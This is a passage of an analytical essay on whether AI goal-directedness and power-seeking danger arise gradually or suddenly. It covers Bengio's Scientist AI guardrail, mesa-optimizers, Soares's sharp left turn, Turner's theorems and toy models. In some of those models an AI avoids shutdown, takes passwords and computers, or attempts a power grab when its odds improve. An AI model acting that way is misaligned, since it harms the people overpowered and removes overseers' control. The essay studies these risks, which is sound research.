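The tool view is also right that agency is partly a matter of design. Engineers choose whether a system stops after each answer, how long its tasks last, and what it can access. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed going much further. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues, argues that the leading companies are on a dangerous path in building ever more capable agents, and proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. Bengio wants to build systems without goals because he thinks capable agents may well acquire dangerous ones, not because he thinks AI systems are tools by nature.

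Scientist AI would try to explain the world without trying to change it. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would keep track of their uncertainty, so the system would give probabilities where a chatbot might give one confident answer. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write, including their attempts to persuade and deceive. Scientist AI would instead treat a written sentence as evidence about why somebody might have written it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

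This is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, with more attention to how developers could avoid training goals into the system, and it faces Gwern's objection too. A guardrail is needed only if other people keep building agents, and a company could turn even a purely explanatory system into an agent. It would only have to ask the system which action is most likely to achieve some result, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. The system would still only be answering questions, and the goal would belong to the company, but the loop as a whole would steer toward that goal and correct its course after setbacks, as the torpedo does.

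## The view that real goals appear at a definite step

Defenders of the step view would look inside such a loop for a specific capacity that they think gives a system real goals. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several candidates. A system can have one and lack the others, so which of today's systems have real goals depends on which capacity is required.

### Choosing for the outcome or from habit

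An animal's lever pressing can be goal-directed or habitual. In goal-directed control, the animal presses because it represents the outcome and the value of that outcome. In habitual control, it presses because pressing was rewarded before, and the outcome plays no part in the choice. The two usually look the same. Someone who drives to the office every weekday may be thinking of the office or just following the usual turns. An observer may find out only when the driver sets off for the supermarket on Saturday and ends up at the office.

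Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran a controlled version of this test. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then they taught some of the rats to dislike the earned food and the others, as a control, to dislike the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the rats came to avoid it because lithium chloride injections made them ill around the time they ate it. Finally, Adams and Dickinson put the rats back in front of the lever but gave them no food.

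Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The last step, testing the rats without pellets, matters most. If pressing had still produced pellets, even a purely habitual rat would have stopped after a few unpleasant mouthfuls. Without pellets, the rats could learn nothing new about pressing, so a rat had a reason to hold back only if it connected the lever with that particular food and no longer wanted the food. The control group also had a food aversion, which later tests showed was about equally strong, so the result could not be due to food aversions making rats press less in general.

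In both of their experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. They had evidently learned that the lever brought this food, not just that pressing was good. When Adams later gave rats much more training, the effect disappeared, and they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, as expected of a habit.

A rat that keeps pressing isn't always acting from habit, though. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and gave them sugar water as the reward in a single session. Half the rats got lithium chloride straight afterwards, which made them ill. The other half got it six hours later, a delay that had not put rats off sugar in earlier experiments. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats that had fallen ill straight away cut back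 on the second action but not on the first. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test cut back on the first action too, which suggests that it wasn't a habit. They seem to have needed the taste to discover that they now disliked the sugar. So an animal can act for an outcome and still fail the test, because its idea of the outcome's value is out of date.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes the two kinds of control as the ends of a spectrum in human behaviour, and notes that one action can come from both at once.

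Some defenders of the step view define agency as something close to goal-directed control. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines it by one essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways, and allows that machines could have it. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of the world that includes itself, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. A person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus does all of this, while a thermostat does none of it. Adlam and colleagues intend their definition to capture everyday human deliberation and accept that biologists may need a looser one.

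They also argue that a capable system needs a model. In principle, a system could look up the right action for every situation in a table, but the table would be impractically large, with an entry for every combination of weather, bus delay and timetable. They cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment. If that is right, there is a limit to what a system can do by habit alone, and an AI agent that manages long and varied tasks has probably met at least the first condition. But predictive models vary in accuracy and in how much of the world they cover, so even this condition doesn't show exactly where the step is.

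### Learning what will be useful later

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, puts the step earlier. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency, which holds that a system acts if it has learned to respond selectively to some feature of its surroundings through an internal state that tracks the feature. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets meets this condition, and so does AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Butlin thinks AlexNet plainly has no goal. During training, it guessed each image's label and was adjusted after the guess was compared with the correct label, but its guesses never affected which image came next.

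DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, received the screen image, chose a button to press, and got only the change in score as feedback. A move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a large reward later, so the program had to learn which moves were useful for getting later rewards. Butlin proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it learns to produce some of its outputs by a process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness.

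DQN's method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every move it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward the program just received, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and all estimates start at zero. At a junction, turning left earns 1 point and ends the game. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a door worth 10 points. The first time the program goes right and through the door, its estimate for the door rises to 5 and its estimate for the right turn stays at zero. The second time, the estimate for the right turn rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, which is more than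 the 1 point for turning left. With practice, the estimates approach 10 for the door and 9 for the right turn.

If the outcome is then devalued, so that reaching the door loses 10 points, the program's estimate for the right turn is still 9. It will go right again, and it will stop only after it has reached the door often enough for the loss to lower that estimate. By the standard of the rat experiment, its behavior is a habit. A program that stores a model of what leads to what, and what each result is worth, can turn left as soon as someone changes the value in the model. Neuroscientists therefore often associate goal-directed control with "model-based" learning and habits with "model-free" learning like DQN's, although some now tie habits to repetition instead.

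So DQN has goals on Butlin's account but has none if real goals require goal-directed control. Butlin would count both kinds of program as agents, though he allows for higher forms of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems that search forward through a model are capable of something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

He accepts an awkward consequence of his account. Researchers could train a second program to copy DQN's moves by showing it the right move for every situation, the way AlexNet learned labels. The copy would play identically but would not be an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to what the moves were useful for. This is a respectable position on what agency is, since a thing's history often matters to what it is, but it is less helpful for predicting danger. A perfect copy of a power-seeking system would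 seek power in all the same situations. The difference in training would matter only in situations the copying didn't cover, where the original might find a new way to its goal and the copy would have no training to guide it.

Butlin writes that untrained programs, which pick their moves at random, "become agents gradually as they learn", because learning explains more and more of what they do. In 2022 he denied that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents, since in that training their outputs never affect their later inputs. Developers now also train models by having them act over many steps in a software environment and rewarding them for how the whole episode turned out, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes. That seems to meet Butlin's condition. An AI agent with both kinds of training would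 then have goals to the extent that the rewards, rather than the text it learned to predict, explain its behaviour.

### Acting for reasons one can reflect on

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard puts an important step much higher, at the ability to ask whether an impulse is a reason to act. An angry person, for example, can decide that the anger is no reason to shout. In her account, a dog can't do this, so its instincts determine what it pursues. She holds that only a being that can reflect in this way is responsible for its goals.

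This is a serious proposal about responsibility, but it is a poor candidate for the point where real goals begin. Korsgaard doesn't deny that the dog acts or that it wants the sausage. Butlin mentions reflection on one's own motives among the features of human agency that don't seem essential to agency in general. Such reflection is close to what Dung calls intentionality, a dimension he leaves out of his account of power-seeking.

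It would also be hard to tell whether an AI system had crossed this line. Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning includes weighing and rejecting reasons. Schulz and Scheuber point out that training text is full of people describing what they think and feel, so a model can produce the expected words by extrapolating from it. Their example is an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored as anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Three models from other companies, whose outputs denied knowledge of the study, predicted the size of the effect from the texts alone. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing a familiar kind of text. The same doubt applies to a model's account of its own reasons.

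### A search inside the trained system

AI safety researchers have been more interested in a learned inner search. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is itself a search, which tries out many versions of a program and keeps changes that score well. Usually this yields a program that follows learned rules. But it might yield a program that does its own searching, looking through possible plans for the one that best meets some objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is a counterpart to "meta", for something a level below.)

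The inner objective may differ from the one the developers trained for, as long as both led to good scores during training. If the exit in every training maze was green, a program that learned to head for green things would seem to be seeking the exit. In a maze with a green cupboard, a program that followed a rule might bump into the cupboard and stop, while one that searched for a way to reach it would find a clever route. Hubinger and colleagues say that a learned algorithm that isn't an optimizer might not pursue an objective so far that the results stop being good.

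This gives a clear reason to think the step matters, since search is how a system finds harmful means that nobody rewarded. But the 2019 paper describes itself as speculative and leaves open whether mesa-optimizers are likely to arise. Search could also develop gradually. A program could look two moves ahead in familiar mazes and rely on rules in others, then come to look further ahead and in more mazes.

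### Reading goals from a model's activations

If goals are something inside a system, researchers might be able to find them there. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a full grid of squares as text and had it move to a goal one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and some full of walls.

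They first looked only at behaviour. Every move the model made in open grids was on a shortest path, as were 67% of its moves in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on incidental features of the layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model took the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the goal in the prompt competed with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

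The useless key is a little like the sucrose that Adams and Dickinson's rats had come to dislike, since neither was worth fetching any more. The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the model's behavior mostly depended on what the key was for, and the remaining 17% looks like habit. The comparison is loose because the key may sometimes have been on the model's path. But the 67% is hard to explain without some tendency to go for keys regardless of their use.

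Arghal and colleagues used probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from the numbers a model computes. One probe predicted what was on each square of the grid. On 11 by 11 grids it got 76% of squares right, while a simpler probe got only 39%, so the information was there but in a form the simpler probe mostly couldn't read. The first probe was poor at identifying walls, but it placed the model's own position and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true locations.

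This rough map may explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the map the probe had recovered, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% needs to be compared with a baseline, because two of the four directions often lead toward the goal on an open grid, so a random move would often be right on the recovered map too. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered map, though this may be because the probe had to pick a single location for the goal.

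Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid and 66% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to have had at least a vague plan, which its reasoning narrowed to the next step.

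The evidence is weakest on whether the goal information found by the probe causes the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal, or the model itself, was somewhere else. If the model had stored the goal where the probe read it, it should have set off for the new location, but it didn't. Its moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Rajcic and Søgaard failed to read a network's task from its weights, whereas here the probe could read the goal's location. But that shows only that the model has registered a fact in its prompt, as it registers the walls, and not that this fact determines its moves.

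### Testing whether a system stores a goal

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal, centers on intervention. It describes goal-directedness as a continuum from simple physical systems through organisms to language models and robots. It also proposes tests to separate the "mere appearance of goals" from mechanisms that really store goal information and keep it stable. The four-premise argument seems to rule out combining a continuum with this distinction.

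In such a test, researchers would find the internal state they suspect encodes the goal and change it, leaving everything else alone. They would then start the system from many places, put obstacles in its way, and see whether it heads for the new target. The planarians whose head pattern experimenters changed come close to passing.

Schulz and Scheuber use a case from psychology to show why behaviour alone may not be enough to settle which explanation of it is right. After receiving shocks they can't control, dogs fail to escape shocks they could end. For decades, psychologists explained this by saying the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another explanation is that passivity is the default response to long-lasting shock, and that an animal with control learns to suppress it. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment until Amat and colleagues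 silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, in a new task, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second explanation had predicted.

Few experiments on AI systems have been this decisive. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or put them into comparable states. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of the three was conclusive.

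The stored-goal test also depends on what counts as storage. If a target set on a dial is enough, even a thermostat is past the step, and knowing where the step is doesn't help us much with AI. Ward (2026) offers a stricter condition, under which an internal state that directs behaviour represents an outcome if and only if it brings that outcome about in a way that isn't tied to one particular behaviour. It is doubtful whether a thermostat's dial meets this condition, but a rat's memory of sugar seems to, because it can lead the rat to press a lever, pull a chain or stay where it is.

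### Whether abilities will leap ahead of alignment

None of these capacities has to arrive suddenly, but in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts a sudden change he calls a "sharp left turn", when an AI system starts to work well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He compares this change to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He expects that the system's alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intended, will not extend to new situations in the same way.

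Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this gave them hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their aim. They invented contraception and kept eating for pleasure. Soares thinks abilities generalise because the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking apply everywhere, so many kinds of training push a system toward them. He sees no comparable pressure pushing its objective toward what people want. He also expects a capable system to have instrumental reasons to resist shutdown, which will tend to override whatever its developers trained into it.

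This differs from the step view, on which a system before the turn only seems to have goals. Soares says a change in ability will reveal that the system's goals were not what its developers thought.

Some critics expect a state or another large organisation to have a slightly weaker system first, which would keep any single system from taking control of the future. Soares answers that humans broke sharply from the trend among animals, for example in how fast and how high they can fly. The critics tend to reply that natural selection didn't search very intelligently, or that humans got ahead by inventing culture, and nothing that arises within our existing culture could gain the same advantage over us. Soares lists these replies but doesn't argue against them, though he allows that developers who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had. His flight example may help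 the critics, because people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built an aircraft. The sudden rise in airspeed came from gradually accumulated knowledge, so a species' achievements can change sharply without a sharp change in its members.

Another reply is that alignment may generalise further than abilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, describes the argument that if an AI system is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations, including ones its developers never imagined. Pessimists answer that this assumes the motivation is robust, which is the point in dispute. The review tries to reconcile the two sides partly through their different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the system and how much it will act alone. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

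Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training doesn't produce the motives developers intend, and that developers must get everything right while the system is still too weak to overpower them. Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He thinks safety depends on controlling both an AI system's motivations and its options. On this view, strange motives are not automatically fatal, because people can also limit what the system could gain by acting on them. This reply works only if those limits hold, and they would be hardest to maintain during the leap in ability that Soares describes.

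Soares concedes that his view is hard to test. He thinks people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and he doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he can't say exactly which thresholds. His argument gives a reason to prepare for a sudden change, but the evolutionary record he relies on is too ambiguous to show that one will happen.

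### A difference in kind need not arrive suddenly

People who argue over whether there is a step often conflate the claim that real goals differ in kind from apparent ones with the claim that real goals appear at a definite moment. Either claim can be true without the other.

A rat might choose by habit 90% of the time and by goal-directed control the other 10%. If Adams and Dickinson's procedure makes it dislike the food completely, it will still press the lever about 90 times in 100 chances, because habit doesn't respond to the change. As the share of goal-directed control rises, the number of presses falls smoothly, to about 80 at 20%, 50 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Yet each choice either used a representation of the food or didn't, and these are two different processes rather than stronger and weaker forms of the same one.

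There may have been a first goal-directed choice, which someone could call the definite step. But the ability behind that choice could itself have formed by degrees, as the rat's expectation of what the lever brings went from barely better than a guess to reliable. The first such choice would be a definite event, but it would matter little, because a rat that acts for an outcome once in a thousand presses is still, for nearly every purpose, a creature of habit.

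The example shows only that a difference in kind can develop gradually. It could also appear suddenly, if engineers connected a planning program to a system that had none. A smooth average may also hide abrupt changes. If 100 rats each switched from habit to goal-directed control overnight, but on different nights, their average would show the same gradual slope.

Premise 2 is that no point on the scale separates systems that only seem to have goals from systems that really have them. This can therefore mean two things. It could mean that nobody could name the exact point, which is probably true, since Butlin's programs become agents gradually and the same could be said of a rat's shifting mixture. Or it could mean that there is no real difference between seeming to have goals and having them. Gradual change doesn't support that claim, and the rat experiments count somewhat against it. The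 boundary would be vague, with a thermostat clearly on one side and a person planning a move abroad clearly on the other.

The vague boundary may also not mark the point where systems become dangerous. DQN has goals on Butlin's account but endangers nobody. The capacity that matters most for power-seeking is probably the ability, shared by goal-directed control and inner search, to find a useful step that has never been rewarded before. A habitual system takes resources only if doing so, or doing something similar, has already brought reward. Such a system could still be dangerous, because developers who train it in a thousand environments where extra computing power helps may give it the habit of acquiring more.

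So someone who thinks danger begins with real goals can accept the first meaning of premise 2 and keep their view. They need only say that real goals and danger both emerge gradually along the scale, unless some switching point makes one of them emerge abruptly.

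## How a gradual change can still produce a sudden danger

Premise 4 is the claim that a danger cannot begin sharply if it rises with a gradual property. People tend to believe this because no single small step seems able to make a difference. They reason that if one AI system is harmless, a slightly more agentic one must be harmless too, and so must the one after that.

### The paradox of the heap

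This way of reasoning is well over two thousand years old. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain can't turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap either. Philosophers call this puzzle, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument works equally well in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one can't change that, so after enough removals a single grain is still a heap.

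People who draw opposite lessons from the graded view are using these two arguments. Some start with a thermostat and, as when adding grains one at a time, find no step at which alarm becomes appropriate. Others start with a system that could disempower humanity and work backward, as when removing grains, until they conclude that recommendation algorithms are dangerous too. If the same reasoning can lead to the conclusion that no system is dangerous or that every system is, it can't help us identify the dangerous ones.

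Most philosophers who write about vagueness reject the claim that one grain never makes a difference, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

On the epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defends, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but nobody can find out what it is. The way people use the word "heap" fixes the number, but too intricately for anyone to trace. Someone who calls the smallest possible heap a heap is right only by luck, because they would have said the same about a pile one grain smaller. If "dangerous" works like this, then in a gradual series of AI systems there is a last harmless one and a first dangerous one, almost identical, and we can't know which they are. Even the theory's defenders admit that it is hard to believe.

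*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the degree theory of truth among the most popular alternatives. On this theory, "this is a heap" can be completely false, completely true or anything in between. The claim that one more grain makes no difference is then almost completely true at each step, but the small shortfalls add up over a million steps.

Supervaluationists think a vague word has several acceptable cutoffs. For example, it may be as reasonable to say that a heap begins at 50 grains as at 200. They count a statement as true if it is true for every acceptable cutoff, and false if it is false for every one. In this example, "one grain makes a heap" is false, but "a hundred grains make a heap" is neither true nor false.

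On all of these theories, one grain clearly isn't a heap and a million grains clearly are, so the lack of a known line in the middle casts no doubt on the ends. But the theories are about when a word applies, not whether a pile of sand will hold when somebody adds another grain. At some point one more grain starts a slide, which is just as sudden even if nobody can say when the pile became a heap.

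### Why epidemics take off

Epidemics show the difference between a vague boundary and a switching point with real numbers. Suppose that each person who catches a disease infects 0.9 others on average. One case leads to 0.9 further cases, those lead to 0.81, and so on, and the total is

$$1+0.9+0.81+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10.$$

If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case averages 5 cases in total. At 0.99 the average is 100. Above 1, each round of infections is on average larger than the one before, until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes with everyone else and nobody catches the disease twice, an outbreak that takes hold at 1.1 infects about 18% of the population. In a city of a million people, going from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the number of cases from an average of about 10 to about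 176,000 if the outbreak takes hold.

"Epidemic" is still a vague word, because no particular number of cases makes an outbreak an epidemic. But the switching point is at 1, and health officials can estimate which side of it an outbreak is on. Infectiousness is gradual, yet it has a definite switching point, so premise 4 is false as a general rule.

Many gradual changes have no switching point. For example, a car's stopping distance grows smoothly with its speed. The epidemic has a switching point because each case can cause further cases, and this feedback either dies out or builds up. Before we expect one in AI systems, we need a mechanism that would produce it. One possible mechanism is choice, because an agent that picks the better of two options will switch from one to the other when their values cross, even if both values change smoothly. The next two examples use invented numbers and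 don't describe any real system.

### A slightly more patient system

Imagine a system that can earn 1 unit of reward per step forever, or earn nothing for 10 steps and then 3 units per step forever. Its discount factor, γ, is the weight it gives each further step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81. The two options are worth

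$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{3\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose an AI system can collect a reward of 1 at every step, or go ten steps without reward and then collect 3 at every step. Its patience is measured by γ, the fraction of a reward's value that remains when the reward is delayed by one step. Waiting is better when 3γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which happens when γ passes about 0.896. At 0.89, collecting immediately is worth 9.09 and waiting is worth 8.50. At 0.90, they are worth 10 and 10.46. If the system would spend the ten steps without reward acquiring computers and account passwords, an observer would see it do its ordinary work at 0.89 and, after a barely noticeable increase in patience, drop that work to gather resources.

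At 0.90, switching to waiting is only about 5% better for the system, but it makes a large difference to the people whose passwords the system takes. An abrupt change in what happens to people can thus occur when the two options are almost equally good for the system.

However, the switching point depends on the size of the later reward. If waiting led to 2 units per step, the system would switch at 0.933, and if it led to 10 units, it would switch at 0.794. A system that meets many opportunities of different sizes would therefore switch on them one at a time as it became more patient, and its overall tendency to gather resources would rise fairly smoothly. For a sudden change overall, many switching points would have to lie close together, or one opportunity would have to matter much more than the rest. An opportunity to escape human control permanently might matter that much.

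### A better chance of success

In the second example, the system's patience stays the same while its chance of seizing power changes. It values complying with people at 60, a successful power grab at 100 and a failed one at 0. If the grab succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p*, so a perfect optimiser complies when *p* is below 0.6 and attempts the grab when *p* is above 0.6.

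Real systems don't always pick the better option. A common way to model this is to let the probability of an attempt follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that depends on how much better one option is than the other:

$$P(\text{attempt})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(100p-60)}}$$

The slope *k* measures how consistently the system picks the better option. When *k* is 0, the system chooses at random, and it gets closer to a perfect optimiser as *k* grows.

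| Chance that the grab would succeed | Probability of an attempt, slope 0.1 | Probability of an attempt, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 27% | almost 0 |
| 55% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 70% | 73% | almost 100% |

The goals and the odds are the same in both columns of probabilities, but the danger rises gradually in one and very steeply in the other. The more consistently the system optimises, the more sharply the danger rises. Since consistency is a large part of goal-directedness, a gradual rise in goal-directedness could turn a gradual danger into a sudden one.

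The two systems would also give people very different amounts of warning. Suppose that each faces this choice a thousand times while its chance of success is 50%. The system with the gentle slope would make about 270 attempts, and about half would fail, so people would discover the danger. The system with the steep slope would have less than a 5% chance of making even one attempt. If its chance of success then rose to 70%, it would attempt the grab almost every time.

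The less consistent system can still be dangerous, though. When an attempt to seize power has a 40% chance of success, it is worth only 40 to the system and complying is worth 60, but the less consistent system still makes the attempt 12% of the time. Its failed attempts would warn people, but some of its attempts would succeed.

This all assumes that the system values a successful grab more than complying. If it also cared somewhat about the people it would be overpowering, success might be worth 75 to it, and the switching point would move from 0.6 to 0.8. If success were worth less than 60, a perfect optimiser would comply whatever its odds. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may also care at least modestly about the welfare of people in other countries. The numerical example doesn't show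 whether capable systems would usually value power that highly.

### Turner's theorems on power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next move. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards counting for less. They asked which moves are optimal for most reward functions, since one could expect those moves from an agent without knowing its reward function.

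In their main example, an agent is at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to step back out of the other. The third leads to a room on the right with two states, and the agent can stay in either. It can't move between the rooms.

They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent that starts there can do on average across many reward functions:

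$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state *s* when the reward function is *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

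If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each of the two states in the right-hand room where the agent can stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The state on the left where the agent can stay falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. Turner and colleagues prove that power, a measure of how useful a position is, changes smoothly with γ, but the best move for a particular agent can still change abruptly, as in the example of the patient system.

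Unlike Tarsney's model, the next step in their argument doesn't require random rewards. If a reward function makes the left exit better than the right, swapping the rewards in the left room with the matching ones in the right room produces a reward function that makes the right exit better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, but some that favour the right have no such partner. Counted this way, most reward functions favour the right room, which has more options.

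Shutdown leaves an agent with the fewest options. Turner and colleagues show that an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future will avoid shutdown under most reward functions. They use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where the game stays on the same final screen forever if a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

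Turner and colleagues then conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower other agents. Their proofs assume that the agent always acts optimally and can see the whole state of its world, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases.

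Even within the model, more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a case where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move toward less power is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power is an average of how good the best result is, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often a move is the best choice. A move can therefore lead to the higher average and still be the worse choice most of the time.

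The larger gap is between optimal policies and trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. Reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, but the trained system may end up with a set of habits instead of seeking more reward. Whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all is, according to the paper, an open empirical question.

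### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could expect from Sia, an ideally rational superintelligence, if we knew nothing about her desires, which he models by drawing them at random. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When there are more than two, he finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her current desires, and options that give her more choices later.

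Gallow finds a bias toward preserving one's desires, which is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Even that bias is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

The bias toward later choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it needn't favour survival, because an option can allow more choices without guaranteeing them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she can play up to nine times, she has ten possible plans, ranging from stopping immediately to playing all nine times. Nine of the ten begin with playing, so if she is equally likely to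 adopt any plan and stick to it, she will probably play, even though playing all nine times would give her only a 19% chance of surviving.

Gallow doubts that a bias toward having more choices would lead Sia to get rid of humanity. Other people force an agent to make choices, so a future without them might contain fewer. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

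Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly about what an agent can care about. In their model, the reward depends on the state the agent is in. Gallow thinks that in the real world, Sia may also care about how she gets there. If she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to take a break to seize the world's computers, even if this would let her calculate more digits later. This is a fair point about agents in general, but it doesn't make random desires reassuring. Gallow also proves that in such a decision, each of *n* options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance, however terrible it is. His results are better read as evidence that we need to know what AI systems want than that they will want harmless things.

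### How much power, and how badly

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but thinks this falls far short of showing that agents would cause a catastrophe. He separates three claims: that some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization); that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit); and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some power, but few would do great harm to get it, and very few want to rule the world.

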